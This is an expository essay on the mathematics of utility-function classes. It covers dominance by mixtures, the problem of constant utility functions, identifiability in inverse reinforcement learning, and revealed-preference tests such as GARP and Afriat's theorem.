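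In *Imprecise and Indeterminate Probabilities* (1999), Levi applies the stricter rule even to agents with indeterminate probabilities, requiring an acceptable option to maximise expected utility under some probability distribution. He thinks most people are unsettled about utilities too. In *Obligation and Permission When There Is a Second Best* (2006), he calls it "extremely unrealistic" to assume that two deliberating people assign a single number to each consequence, but quite realistic to say that they are committed to sets of permissible utility functions.

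The exact test also works when the menu is infinite, but then a class may rule out every action. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane's *Coherent Choice Functions under Uncertainty* gives the example of an agent that wants as much as possible of some quantity and can have any amount below 1. Whatever amount it picks, a larger one is available. On a finite menu, each utility function in the class has at least one best action, so the class can't rule out every action.

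### One mixture that beats an action for every member

Neither the apple nor the banana beats the cherry's utility of 0.4 for every member of the class, but a coin toss between them does. Its expected utility is 0.5t + 0.5(1 − t) = 0.5, whatever t is. A *mixture* is a random choice among actions with fixed probabilities, and its expected utility is the probability-weighted average of theirs. Any mixture of the apple and the banana that gives the apple a probability strictly between 0.4 and 0.6 beats the cherry for every t.

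This is an instance of a general theorem. Suppose the menu is finite and the class is convex and compact. (With finitely many outcomes, a class is compact if its utilities are bounded and it contains its boundary.) Then the class rules out an action b if and only if some mixture of actions on the menu has higher expected utility than b for every utility function in the class.

Mathematicians and economists have found versions of this result several times. *Justifiability and Dominance* (Battigalli, 2026) traces it to the statistician Abraham Wald in the 1940s and credits the game theorist David Pearce with the last rediscovery, in 1984. In Pearce's version, which is about games, a strategy is a best response to some belief about what the opponents will do if and only if no single mixture of strategies does better than it whatever they do. Each belief corresponds to a utility function in the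 class.

*Dominance and Optimality* (Cheng and Börgers, 2023) proves a single version that covers beliefs, utility functions for money and several other cases. Its proof method comes from Peter Fishburn's *Separation theorems and expected utilities*, published nine years before Pearce's paper.

Half of the theorem holds for any class. If a mixture beats b for some member, at least one action in the mixture also beats b for that member, because an average can't be higher than every value in it. So if one mixture beats b for all the members, b is not best for any of them.

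For the other half, write σ for a mixture and let

D(σ, u) = EU(σ) − EU(b) under u

be what a member u gains if the agent replaces b with σ. Suppose the class rules out b. Every member then has a mixture with a positive gain, since the mixture can simply put all its probability on an action that the member likes better. The largest gain a member can get changes continuously with u, and the class is compact, so for some member this largest gain is as small as it ever gets. Call that smallest value v. It is positive, because it belongs to an actual member of the class. In symbols,

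min over u of (max over σ of D(σ, u)) = v > 0.

Here we pick the mixture after seeing the utility function. The theorem needs a mixture picked before seeing it. In general that is harder, in the same way that it is harder to play rock, paper, scissors if you have to show your hand first. But von Neumann's minimax theorem removes the disadvantage when D is linear in both arguments and both choices come from compact convex sets. (His original theorem covers mixtures of finitely many options on each side, and later versions cover the general case.) It follows that

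max over σ of (min over u of D(σ, u)) = v.

The mixture that achieves this maximum gains at least v for every member, which completes the proof. In the fruit example, the member with the least to gain is t = 0.5, which gains only 0.1 from swapping the cherry for either of the other fruits. The coin toss gains exactly 0.1 for every member.

Battigalli's proof has the same structure, with D as the player's incentive to deviate from a given action. In *Equivalence between best responses and undominated strategies*, Zimper (2005) writes that Pearce also argued from a zero-sum game. Zimper extends the result from finite to compact strategy sets.

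Fishburn's method is easier to picture. For each member, we list what it gains from swapping b for each of the other actions. With the cherry at 0.4, the list for member t is (t − 0.4, 0.6 − t). On a graph, these lists form a straight line from (−0.4, 0.6) to (0.6, −0.4). The class would permit the cherry if this line touched the region where neither number is positive, but it passes above and to the right of that region. We can therefore draw a second line that separates the first from the region, and its slope gives the probabilities in the mixture. Here the two numbers in every list add up to 0.2, so equal probabilities give an expected gain of 0.1 for every member.

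### What the theorem is useful for

To show that a class permits an action, a modeller only has to find one utility function in the class for which the action is best. The theorem lets a modeller show that a class rules out an action by finding one mixture, instead of checking what could be infinitely many functions. Because the gain D is linear in u, it is always smallest at a corner of the class, meaning a member that isn't an average of others, so for the fruits it is enough to check t = 0 and t = 1.

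The mixture is only a way of testing b, so the agent doesn't have to be able to toss a coin. Making the mixture available doesn't change which of the original actions the class permits, because for any one member a mixture is never better than the best action in it. Under Walley's rule, it can. That rule accepts the safe bet when the agent can choose only among the three bets, but rejects it once the agent can also toss a coin between the risky ones. As Schervish and colleagues report, Walley proved that his rule and Levi's agree when the menu already contains every mixture and the set of probabilities is closed and convex.

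The theorem also restores the stronger meaning of Hoagy's sentence in a new form. A compact convex class can rule out an action b only if one particular mixture has higher expected utility than b for every member. The members may still disagree about every pair of actions on the menu, as the whole class does about the fruits.

An action that ties for best counts as permitted throughout, so a class can permit actions that an agent has little reason to take. In an example of Battigalli's, a player's opponent may go left or right. The player's first action yields 4 if the opponent goes left and 1 if the opponent goes right, while the second yields 4 and 0. The second is never better, but the class of all beliefs permits it because a player who is certain that the opponent will go left finds the two equally good.

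Cheng and Börgers give a stricter test for a finite menu and a convex class. An action is the only best choice for some member if and only if no mixture of the other actions is at least as good for every member. Under further conditions, an agent can ignore every action that fails this test and still have a best action left, whatever its utility function. They suggest that the agent would ignore these actions if attention took even a tiny effort.

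### Classes with a missing edge

The theorem can fail if a convex class contains part of its boundary but not all of it. *An Efficiency Theorem for Incompletely Known Preferences* (Carroll, 2010) gives an example in which the agent can get a, b or c. The class contains every function that ranks b above a, and every function that ranks a and b equal and c above both.

Under every utility function in the class, some option is better than a, so the class rules a out. But no single mixture is better than a under all of them. If the mixture includes any chance of c, it is worse than a under functions that rank b above a but c far below a. If it doesn't, it is no better than a under functions that rank a and b equally.

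Schervish and colleagues give a similar example with probabilities. There are three states, and the agent chooses among three gambles. The first pays 0.2 in every state, the second pays 1 in the first state only, and the third pays −1.8, 1.2 and 0.2 in the three states respectively. Their convex set of probabilities leaves out part of one edge, including the point (0.2, 0.4, 0.4). The third gamble is never best in this set, yet no mixture of the other two beats it at every point. Adding (0.2, 0.4, 0.4) to the set makes the third gamble permitted, because all three gambles have an expected value of 0.2 there.

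In each of these examples, some alternative is at least as good for every member and strictly better for some (b in Carroll's example, and the gamble that always pays 0.2 in the other). Cheng and Börgers prove that this much is always true when the menu is finite and the class is convex, even if the class isn't compact, so a missing edge only weakens the theorem's conclusion.

On a finite menu, the mixture theorem holds for a class that contains none of its boundary. Carroll's main theorem covers classes of this kind and allows for more than one agent. A planner must choose a lottery over policies and knows only that each person's utility function lies in a certain convex set, as when a school district asks families for only their first few choices of school. If no other lottery is guaranteed to make someone better off and nobody worse off, then the sets contain utility functions under which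 the planner's lottery is Pareto efficient, meaning that nobody can gain without someone else losing. With one person, "Pareto efficient" just means best, so the result is the mixture theorem.

When the menu is infinite, a class can rule out an action even if no single alternative or lottery is better for every member. In another of Carroll's examples, the agent chooses an amount x between 0 and 1, and its utility is ax − bx², where a and b can be any positive numbers. We can think of x as the dose of a drug with benefits ax and side effects bx². A dose of zero has zero utility, and for each member, any positive dose below a/b has positive utility, so the class rules out zero. But no fixed dose or lottery over doses is better than zero for every member, because b can be arbitrarily large relative to a. If the modeller knew that a/b was at least 0.2, a dose of 0.1 would be better than zero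 for every member.

*Scalarization Methods and Expected Multi-Utility Representations* (Evren, 2012) proves the result for infinitely many prizes, provided that the class is compact and convex and that the menu contains all mixtures of its lotteries. Without compactness, the result can fail throughout the space of lotteries. In Evren's example, where prizes lie between 0 and 1, every lottery has others arbitrarily close to it that nothing dominates but that no suitable utility function selects.

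### Classes with a gap in the middle

Convexity matters more in practice, because a modeller can easily leave out the averages of a class's members. Suppose the cherry is still worth 0.6, but t can only be 0 or 1. The banana is worth 1 if t = 0, and the apple is worth 1 if t = 1, so the cherry is not optimal for either member and the class rules it out. But no mixture beats the cherry for both members. A mixture that gives the apple with probability q and otherwise the banana is worth q to one member and 1 − q to the other. These values add up to 1, so they can't both be above 0.6.

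The theorem implies that if no mixture beats the cherry, some average of the two members must permit it, and the average at t = 0.5 does. The class of x and √x has the same problem, because no mixture of A and C beats B under both functions. A mixture must give C a probability above 0.4 to beat B under u(x) = x, but below about 0.18 to beat B under √x. This is why B became permitted once the modeller added the averages.

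Sometimes it's right to leave the averages out. If the modeller knows that the agent is one of two people, one who wants only apples and one who wants only bananas, then the agent can't have t = 0.5, and the prediction that nobody will take the cherry is sound. For such a class, the exact test gives the correct answer and only the search for a mixture fails.

Probabilities provide another reason. Seidenfeld and colleagues consider an agent who is sure that two events are independent but unsure how likely they are. Suppose two coins are independent, and either each lands heads 10% of the time or each lands heads 90% of the time. If we average the two possibilities equally, each coin has a 50% chance of heads, but the chance that both land heads is (0.01 + 0.81)/2 = 0.41, not the 0.25 that independence requires. The average makes the coins dependent, even though the agent was sure they were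 independent.

Comparing actions two at a time can't reveal a gap of this kind. If one action beats another at t = 0 and at t = 1, it also beats it at every value in between, so the two-member class and the class with the whole range rule out the same actions in every pair. A menu of three can distinguish the two classes. If the cherry is worth exactly 0.5, the only member that permits it is t = 0.5, where all three fruits tie, so a class permits the cherry on this menu if and only if it contains that member. Seidenfeld and colleagues prove that a menu like this exists for every probability distribution over finitely many states, so under Levi's rule any two different sets of probabilities lead to different choices on some menu.

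A modeller can create a gap just by excluding indifferent agents. Carroll's example is the class of all utility functions that assign different numbers to two outcomes, a and b. If the menu contains only a and b, the class permits both. If the agent can also toss a fair coin between them, the class rules out the toss, because every member prefers one of the outcomes and would rather have it for certain. But no other lottery is better than the toss for every member, since any other lottery makes one of the two outcomes less likely, and some members prefer that outcome. Adding one function with u(a) = u(b) would close the gap, because the class would then permit everything on the menu, including the toss.

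## Why must the constant utility function be excluded, and is that enough?

Hoagy warns that almost any natural class contains a "degenerate utility function" under which all results are equally good, and that a modeller has to exclude it deliberately to make predictions. This is the constant utility function. It gives every outcome the same number, so no option on any menu is better than another, and a class that contains it permits every action.

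The three money lotteries show how much can depend on this one function. A pays £3 for certain, B gives an even chance of £10, and C gives a one-in-ten chance of £80. Suppose the modeller assumes only that utility is linear in money:

u(x) = kx + c, where k and c can be any numbers.

The expected utilities of A, B and C are then 3k + c, 5k + c and 8k + c. If k is positive, C is best. If k is negative, A is best. If k is zero, all three have expected utility c, so the class permits all of them. Excluding k = 0 rules out B but still permits A and C, because 5 lies between 3 and 8 and so B is never best when k is nonzero. Excluding any other single value of k would not change which lotteries the class permits.

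(Leaving out k = 0 creates a gap like the one in Carroll's coin-toss example. No mixture of A and C beats B for every remaining member, since its mean payoff would have to be above £5 for agents that want more money and below £5 for agents that want less. The modeller has to use the exact test.)

Excluding the constant function has less effect on other classes. If utility can be any quadratic function of money, the class includes 100x − x², which gives A 291, B 450 and C 160, so B is best. The function x still permits C, and −x still permits A. The class therefore permits all three lotteries with or without the constant function.

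### Why natural classes contain it

Most descriptions of a class say what utility may depend on or what shape the function may have. A constant function meets the first kind of description because it depends on nothing, and it meets most of the second kind too. It is linear with a slope of zero, a polynomial of degree zero, continuous, and infinitely differentiable. It also meets the requirement that the agent never prefers less money to more, because an agent that doesn't care about money never prefers less of it.

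The constant function can also enter a class through steps taken for mathematical convenience. Making a class convex adds the constant function if the class contains both x and −x. If a class contains x, x/10, x/100 and so on, its members get arbitrarily close to zero, so adding the boundary of the class, as the mixture theorem requires, also adds the constant function. Requiring utility to be *strictly* increasing excludes the constant function but still allows functions arbitrarily close to it.

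### Does the condition already exclude it?

A commenter on Hoagy's post replied that the warning "seems unnecessary", because the attainable utility doesn't change for a constant function. An agent's attainable utility is how much utility it could get from its present position. The vocabulary suggests that the commenter was probably Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher who worked on this idea. Turner described one use of it on AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI safety research. The designer gives an agent a task and penalizes any change in the agent's ability to achieve a range of other goals, which researchers generated at random in the early experiments. If one of those goals were a constant function, it would add nothing to the penalty, because no action could change how much of that utility the agent could get.

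The comment is right about Hoagy's condition. Actions never change expected utility under a constant function, so any class that meets the condition already excludes constant functions.

But a modeller usually starts from a description, such as "linear in money", and checks the condition afterwards. The linear class fails on every menu. The modeller learns from the warning that a single kind of member causes the failure on the lottery menu, so they can remove it and keep the rest of the class. The condition is also stricter than the warning, because it excludes every function that is flat on the menu, and many non-constant functions are flat on some menu.

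### Members that tie without being constant

Excluding the constant function is enough in the fruit cycle. Only a function that gives all three fruits the same number makes every choice in the cycle optimal. So once constant functions are excluded, the class of all utility functions on the three fruits rules out the choices themselves, not just the corresponding strict preferences.

If the outcomes also include a plum, excluding the constant function no longer helps. A function that gives the plum 1 and the other three fruits 0 is not constant, and it still permits the cycle.

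Lotteries can also tie in expected utility by coincidence, even when the agent cares about every difference between outcomes. Suppose an agent assigns a utility of 0 to getting nothing, 1 to £3, 2 to £10 and 10 to £80. It always prefers more money to less, but A, B and C all have an expected utility of 1. The class of strictly increasing functions therefore permits all three lotteries, although it contains no constant function.

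A large enough class always contains such a function. A member is flat on a menu of three actions if it satisfies two equations, one setting the utility of the first action equal to that of the second, and the other setting the utility of the second equal to that of the third. There are four possible amounts of money here, so if getting nothing has utility 0, three utilities remain to be chosen. Two equations of this kind in three unknowns always have a solution other than zero everywhere.

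A strictly increasing utility function can permit the usual Allais choices in the same way. Let u(0) = 0, u(1M) = 10 and u(5M) = 11. W, the certain million, is worth 10, and X is worth 0.89 × 10 + 0.10 × 11 = 10. In the second pair, Y is worth 0.11 × 10 = 1.1 and Z is worth 0.10 × 11 = 1.1. An agent with these utilities is indifferent within each pair, so it may choose W and Z. The class of strictly increasing functions still excludes the usual strict preferences.

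A small change to one lottery closes this escape. Suppose X's chance of 5 million rises from 10% to 10.1% and its chance of nothing falls from 1% to 0.9%. Choosing W over the improved X requires

0.11u(1M) ≥ 0.101u(5M) + 0.009u(0),

and choosing Z over Y still requires

0.10u(5M) + 0.01u(0) ≥ 0.11u(1M).

Together, the two give u(0) ≥ u(5M). No agent that strictly prefers 5 million to nothing can make both choices, however it breaks ties.

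### Members that are nearly constant

Nearly constant utility functions cause no problem if agents maximise exactly, because any positive spread in expected utility across the menu rules out at least one action. But an agent that accepts any action whose expected utility is within d of the best will accept the whole menu whenever the spread is d or less. If u(x) = kx with k positive, the spread is 5k, so an agent with d = 0.01 accepts all three lotteries when k is 0.002 or less. For any positive d, some k is small enough to make the agent accept everything, so the class of all positive k rules out nothing.

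This conclusion depends on the scale of the utilities, which has no meaning for an exact maximiser. To give d a meaning, the modeller has to fix the scale, for example by giving each member's worst outcome 0 and its best outcome 1:

(u − lowest u) / (highest u − lowest u)

If the possible amounts run from £0 to £80, rescaling utility to run from 0 to 1 turns every linear function with a positive slope into x/80 and every one with a negative slope into 1 − x/80. Rescaling a constant function would require dividing by zero, so it is excluded.

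| Function | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| x/80 | 0.0375 | 0.0625 | 0.1 |
| 1 − x/80 | 0.9625 | 0.9375 | 0.9 |

B falls short of the best lottery by 0.0375 in the top row and by 0.025 in the bottom row. The class therefore still rules out B if d is below 0.025. If d is 0.0625 or more, it rules out nothing.

Normalising the range doesn't guarantee much spread on any particular menu. If the agent could also win £8 million elsewhere, the normalised function is x/8,000,000, and its spread on A, B and C is less than a millionth. The modeller must therefore also require that every member's spread on the menu is greater than d. This condition is necessary for an agent with a tolerance, just as positive spread is for an exact maximiser.

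Economists use a similar requirement when they test whether a shopper maximises utility. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, point out that a constant utility function explains every possible record of purchases, which economists usually prevent by assuming that some slightly different basket would always be better. They also describe a model of shoppers who can't tell apart baskets with nearly equal utility. Each basket y has a positive threshold δ(y), and a shopper may pass over y for a basket that is worse by no more than δ(y). If that were all, a large enough threshold would excuse any purchase. So the model also requires that when basket x contains more than y, it is better by more than the threshold:

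U(x) > U(y) + δ(y).

Purchases fit this model if and only if they contain no cycle in which the shopper buys each basket when the next one is strictly cheaper. A shopper with a threshold can buy the first of two baskets when the second is strictly cheaper, and later buy the second when both cost the same, but an exact maximiser who always wants more can't. Neither shopper can buy each basket on a day when the other basket is strictly cheaper.

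Nearly constant functions also show that raw utility values are a poor guide to how similar two members of the class are. For amounts up to £80, 0.001x and −0.001x never differ by more than 0.16, but one agent takes C and the other takes A. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, make the same point about tiny multiples of the same function with opposite signs. Their distance measure rescales each function before comparing them, so such a pair is at distance 1, the maximum.

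One of the scales they consider is the spread, the value of the best way of behaving minus the value of the worst. If the modeller divides by the spread on the menu, every utility function that isn't constant on the menu has a spread of exactly 1, so none is nearly constant there. This makes sense if the agent ignores differences that are small compared with what is at stake in this decision. If it ignores differences that are small compared with everything it cares about, the modeller should normalise over all outcomes and check the spread on the menu separately.

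### Constant rewards in inverse reinforcement learning

The constant function causes the most trouble for an observer who wants to learn an agent's goals from its behaviour. In reinforcement learning, a *reward function* assigns a number to each state the agent can be in, and the agent maximises its expected total reward, usually giving later rewards less weight. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward function from observed behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced it to machine learning in 2000.

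*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) distinguishes two reasons why an observer may fail to find the true reward function. *Representational unidentifiability* is ambiguity that no experiment can remove. It includes the same rescaling and shifting that make no difference to utilities, and constant reward, which makes every behaviour optimal. *Experimental unidentifiability* arises when two reward functions would lead to different behaviour in some environment, but the observer hasn't yet seen the agent in such an environment.

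Their example of experimental unidentifiability is an agent in a maze that always takes the shortest path to square x. This behaviour fits an agent that likes only x, but it also fits one that gets a smaller reward at square y and passes through y whenever this doesn't lengthen the route. An experimenter who moves the walls can find out that y is rewarding, and then that the agent goes to y instead of x when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4.

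No number of experiments, however the walls are arranged, can rule out a constant reward. Each observation gives a set of inequalities requiring the agent's action to be at least as good as the alternatives. A reward of zero everywhere satisfies them all, because each becomes 0 ≥ 0.

Amin and Singh show that an algorithm guaranteed to report constant reward correctly must fail for some other reward functions. An agent with constant reward is indifferent between all actions, so it may behave exactly like an agent with some other reward function R. The algorithm then receives the same data in both cases and has to give the same answer. If that answer is "constant", it is wrong about the agent with reward R.

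They therefore count an algorithm as successful if it finds the agent's reward function, up to a change of units, whenever that function isn't constant. If the function is constant, the algorithm may return anything. To compare answers, they normalise rewards as above, so 1, 2, 3 and 4 become 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and they represent every constant function by zeros.

With this definition, an experimenter who can rearrange the environment at will needs very few experiments. To find the best state, the experimenter pairs up the states and lets the agent either stay in its current state or move to the other one in the pair. Each round eliminates half the candidates. The same method finds the worst state. Then, for every other state, the experimenter offers the agent a choice between that state for certain and a gamble between the best and the worst, and adjusts the odds until the agent is close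 to indifferent. Each experiment can cover all these states together, and it halves the remaining uncertainty about their utilities.

With 1,024 states, ten experiments find the best state, ten more find the worst, and another ten measure every remaining reward to within 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. In general, for d states and an error of at most ε, the number of experiments grows only in proportion to log(d/ε).

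Amin and Singh admit that real experimenters seldom have this much control. When only a limited set of environments is available, they propose choosing the one guaranteed to eliminate the most reward functions, given the agent's behaviour so far. They prove that this strategy needs at most a logarithmic factor more experiments than the best possible one.

They also simulated an agent on a grid of 100 squares, where one square gave a reward of 10, five gave 1 and the rest gave 0. They tried inferring the rewards from one maze at a time, for 100 random mazes, using a standard rule to pick one reward function among those that fit. Even with the best combination of maze and settings, the inferred reward for some square was off by more than 5 on average.

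### What happens to an indifferent agent

Excluding constant reward has a drawback, because some agents may be indifferent. Amin and Singh's algorithm for the unrestricted experimenter always gives one state a reward of 0 and another a reward of 1, so it attributes preferences to an agent that has none.

Suppose an agent doesn't care which fruit it gets and always takes the one whose name comes first in the alphabet. It takes the apple over the banana and the cherry, and the banana over the cherry. A modeller who has excluded constant functions will conclude that the agent likes apples best and cherries least, and offering the same fruits again will only strengthen that conclusion.

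An indifferent agent that tosses a coin for each pair can go wrong in the modeller's eyes in another way. With three fruits, it has a 3/4 chance of appearing to have tastes, because six of the eight patterns match a ranking. If its choices form a cycle instead, no member explains them once the constant function is gone. The modeller then has to conclude that the agent isn't maximising any function in the class, although every choice it made was optimal. With five fruits there are 1,024 patterns and only 120 match a ranking, so the agent would look inconsistent about 88% of the time. (A model of noisy choice can treat this agent better, because in such a model a constant function predicts random choices.)

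Amin and Singh reply that observers usually want to explain an agent they already believe has goals. That seems reasonable for a mouse in a maze or a customer on a website, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know whether a system has goals at all. If the system is Shah's twitching robot, excluding the constant function assumes part of the answer.

### What an observer can identify with more information

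An observer who knows every action the agent would accept can learn more than one who sees only the action it takes. Skalse and Abate note that if every action is optimal in every state, all ways of behaving must have the same value. This observer can therefore recognise an indifferent agent. But they also prove that the full set of optimal actions doesn't generally reveal how the agent ranks all its ways of behaving. It is guaranteed to do so only when there is one state and two actions. With three actions, for example, knowing that one is best doesn't show which of the others is worse.

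Indifference doesn't show that the reward is constant, either. Skalse and Abate call a reward function *trivial* if all ways of behaving have the same expected total, and some trivial functions vary a great deal. Suppose a robot starts in a hall and can move between it and a kitchen, with each step's reward counting 0.9 times as much as the previous step's. The reward is 9 for entering the kitchen, −10 for leaving it, −1 for each step spent staying there, and 0 for staying in the hall. If the robot always stays in the hall, its total is 0. If it enters the kitchen and stays, it gains 9 and then loses 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 and so on, which adds up to 9, so its total is also 0. Every other plan has the same total.

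This is an example of *potential shaping*. We can give each state s any number Φ(s), called its potential, and add

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s′, where γ is the discount factor. Over time, these additions cancel except for the potential of the starting state, which the agent can't change. In the example, γ is 0.9, the kitchen's potential is 10 and the hall's is 0.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, study agents that take better actions more often but take every action sometimes. A constant reward no longer fits everything such an agent might do, but many different rewards still fit the same behaviour. With 10 states and 3 actions, there are 30 rewards to find. The action probabilities in each state must add up to 1, so observing them gives only 20 independent numbers and leaves 10 rewards free, one for each state.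 *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) likewise states that if rewards depend on both state and action, behaviour in one environment reveals them only up to a potential, however much data the observer has.

Cao and colleagues prove that an observer can recover the rewards up to an added constant by watching the agent under two different discount factors, or in two sufficiently different environments. The robot example shows why a second discount factor helps. If each step counted for only half as much as the one before, the robot would no longer be indifferent, because entering the kitchen and staying would be worth 9 − 1 = 8, while staying in the hall would still be worth 0.

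Practical algorithms still have to exclude constant rewards. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) warns that a solver may return a constant reward, since the usual inequalities allow it. One remedy it considers is to require undemonstrated actions to be worse by some positive amount, which is a kind of minimum spread. Another is to pick the reward function under which the demonstrators outperform a known bad policy by the most, since that margin is zero under a constant reward. The survey *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) finds margins of this kind already in Ng and Russell's work.

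*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) avoids excluding constant functions by letting the observer vary a task reward, which is added to the person's own unknown reward. The person maximises the sum. Suppose they can stay where they are or move to a reference state with a total reward of 0. If they stay when the task reward for staying is −0.2 but leave when it is −0.3, their own reward for staying must be between 0.2 and 0.3. An indifferent person stays for any positive task reward and leaves for any negative one, so the observer can tell that their own reward is zero.

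Adding a known reward also fixes the scale, so only an added constant remains unidentified. The number of demonstrations needed grows in proportion to log(1/ε), and the result holds for constant rewards too. But the observer has to know how much the person cares about the task reward. Someone who is also indifferent to the task reward might stay no matter what the observer offered, and would then look like someone who values the place as highly as the model allows.

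## How do the choices on offer decide how much is ruled out?

An experimenter who can move the walls of a maze decides which menus the agent faces. Economists who study shopping usually have to accept the menus set by prices and incomes, and they have worked out in detail how much behaviour a class of utility functions rules out on those menus.

### Two shopping trips

Suppose a shopper buys only apples and bananas, in any amounts, and write (4, 2) for a basket of four apples and two bananas. The shopper's *budget* is the set of baskets they can afford, and the *budget line* is the set of those that use up all their money.

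On Monday, apples cost £2 and bananas £1, and a shopper spends £10 on 4 apples and 2 bananas, or (4, 2). On Tuesday the prices are reversed, and the shopper spends £10 on (2, 4). Each basket would have cost only £8 on the other day. Swapping the purchases would therefore have left £2 each day, enough for two more bananas on Monday and two more apples on Tuesday, making the baskets (2, 6) and (6, 2). Any utility function that increases with the amount of each fruit gives these baskets a higher total utility than the original two, so no such function can make both original purchases best.

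Economists generalise this argument with the idea of *revealed preference*, which Paul Samuelson introduced in 1938. On trip t, the shopper faces prices pᵗ and buys basket xᵗ. Any basket x would cost pᵗ · x at those prices. The purchase reveals a preference for xᵗ over y if pᵗ · y ≤ pᵗ · xᵗ, because the shopper could have bought y instead. If y was strictly cheaper, the purchase reveals a strict preference. The *generalised axiom of revealed preference*, or GARP, rules out any chain of purchases in which each reveals a preference for its basket over the next one and the last reveals a strict preference for its basket over the first. The shopper's two trips form such a chain.

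A small change in one basket can decide whether purchases violate GARP. *Goodness-of-fit and utility estimation* (Lanier and Quah, 2024) gives an example in which a shopper spends £12 on each trip, at the same prices as above, and buys (4, 4) and then (2, 5). The second basket would have cost £9 on the first trip, and the first would have cost exactly £12 on the second, so the purchases violate GARP. If the shopper had instead bought (3.99, 4.02) on the first trip, that basket would have cost £12.03 on the second, and the purchases would satisfy GARP.

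### Afriat's theorem

A constant utility function fits every record of purchases, so GARP tests utility maximisation only if the class excludes constant functions. The class must also exclude any function that is flat over everything the shopper can afford. For example, a shopper might want a thousand apples, have no use for fewer, and be unable to afford that many.

The usual restriction is *local non-satiation*, which requires every basket to have a better one within any given distance, however small. A constant function fails it, and so does any function with a flat patch or a peak. A shopper with a locally non-satiated function always spends the whole budget, because any basket below the budget line has a better one nearby that is still affordable.

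The same argument shows why GARP is necessary. If y was strictly cheaper than the purchase xᵗ, then some basket z near y was both affordable and better than y. The shopper chose xᵗ when z was affordable, so U(xᵗ) ≥ U(z) > U(y). A chain that violates GARP would then require its first basket to have a higher utility than itself.

The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that GARP is also sufficient. In the version that Dziewulski and colleagues give, the following statements are equivalent for any finite record of purchases:

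1. Some locally non-satiated preference ranking makes every purchase at least as good as anything else the shopper could afford.
2. The record satisfies GARP.
3. There are numbers uᵗ and positive numbers λᵗ such that uˢ ≤ uᵗ + λᵗ pᵗ · (xˢ − xᵗ) for every pair of trips s and t.
4. Some continuous, concave and strictly increasing utility function makes every purchase best on its budget.

In the third statement, uᵗ stands for the utility of the basket from trip t, and λᵗ for the utility of an extra pound on that trip. A computer can search for these numbers by linear programming. Once it has found them, the function

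U(x) = min over t of [uᵗ + λᵗ pᵗ · (x − xᵗ)]

fits all the purchases.

Take the improved plan, (2, 6) on Monday and (6, 2) on Tuesday. Each basket would have cost £14 on the other trip, so neither purchase reveals anything about the other basket. Setting both u's to 0 and both λ's to 1 satisfies the inequalities, because 0 ≤ 14 − 10. For a apples and b bananas, the resulting function is

U(a, b) = min(2a + b − 10, a + 2b − 10).

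The first term is how far the basket's cost on Monday exceeds £10. It can't be positive for a basket the shopper can afford that day, so no such basket has a utility above 0. The purchase (2, 6) has a utility of 0, since its two terms are 0 and 4. The same argument applies to Tuesday, using the second term.

A utility function is concave if the utility of a mix of two baskets is never below the corresponding average of their utilities. Afriat's formula takes the smallest of several linear functions, which is always concave. So if any locally non-satiated function fits a record, a concave one fits it too. Concavity has no testable implications here (Crawford and De Rock, 2013, *Empirical Revealed Preference*).

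Suppose a shopper's utility is a² + b², which isn't concave and favours a lot of one fruit over a balance of both. Because ordinary budget lines are straight, the shopper buys only the cheaper fruit, which is also the best choice under the concave function a + b. If the prices are equal, every basket on the line is best under a + b, including the one the shopper buys. The shopper's choices from ordinary budgets therefore can't distinguish the two functions.

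Choices between particular baskets can show that a shopper's utility function isn't concave. The shopper's utility, x² + y², is 100 for (10, 0) and for (0, 10) but only 72 for (6, 6), so the shopper prefers each of the first two baskets to the third. A concave function that permits both choices would have to make (5, 5), which is halfway between (10, 0) and (0, 10), at least as good as (6, 6). A strictly increasing function can't do this, because (5, 5) contains less of each fruit. The class of strictly increasing concave functions therefore rules out a pattern on these menus that the wider class of strictly increasing functions permits. Demuynck and Hjertstrand (2019), in *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory*, note that quasi-concavity, a weaker property, also becomes testable when budgets aren't linear.

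### The same class on different budgets

To measure how much GARP rules out on Monday and Tuesday, suppose a shopper picks a basket at random on each budget line, with every point equally likely. The two lines cross at 3⅓ apples and 3⅓ bananas. Monday's basket can contain from zero to five apples, and it would have been affordable on Tuesday only if it has at least 3⅓, which is true on a third of Monday's line. By the same reasoning, a third of Tuesday's line lies inside Monday's budget. The shopper violates GARP only if both purchases fall in these thirds, which happens one time in nine.

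In the next table, Monday's budget stays fixed and the second budget varies. Every row uses the class of locally non-satiated utility functions.

| Second budget | Chance that a random shopper violates GARP |
|---|---|
| Apples £1, bananas £2, £10 to spend | 11.1% |
| Apples £1, bananas £2, £16 to spend | 6.1% |
| Apples £1, bananas £2, £25 to spend | 0 |
| Apples £2, bananas £1, £20 to spend | 0 |

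With £25, the shopper can afford any basket on Monday's line with money left over, so the lines never cross. Any second purchase reveals a preference over Monday's basket, but no basket on the second line was affordable on Monday, so Monday's purchase cannot reveal the opposite preference. Choices therefore cannot violate GARP when prices stay the same and only income changes. Echenique, Lee and Shum mention this as a known weakness of GARP tests, which can have little power when spending varies a lot relative to prices. They use supermarket purchases partly because prices there change often relative to spending.

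Even a small difference in prices can be enough to rule out a lot of behaviour. If apples cost £1.01 and bananas £1 on one trip, and the prices are reversed on the next, a shopper who spends £10 at random on each trip violates GARP almost a quarter of the time. But a violation wastes at most about 10p on either trip. The class therefore rules out all these violations if the shopper maximises exactly, but none of them if the shopper overlooks differences of 10p.

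The first purchase also affects how much the class rules out on the second trip. After seeing the shopper buy (4, 2) on Monday, an observer can predict that Tuesday's basket will contain more than 3⅓ apples. After seeing (2, 6), the observer can't exclude any basket on Tuesday's line.

### A condition for several menus

A class can rule out an action on a given menu only if none of its members is flat on that menu. For a pattern of choices over several menus, the necessary condition is weaker. No member can be flat on all of the menus, because every action on every menu would then be best for that member, and the class would permit every pattern.

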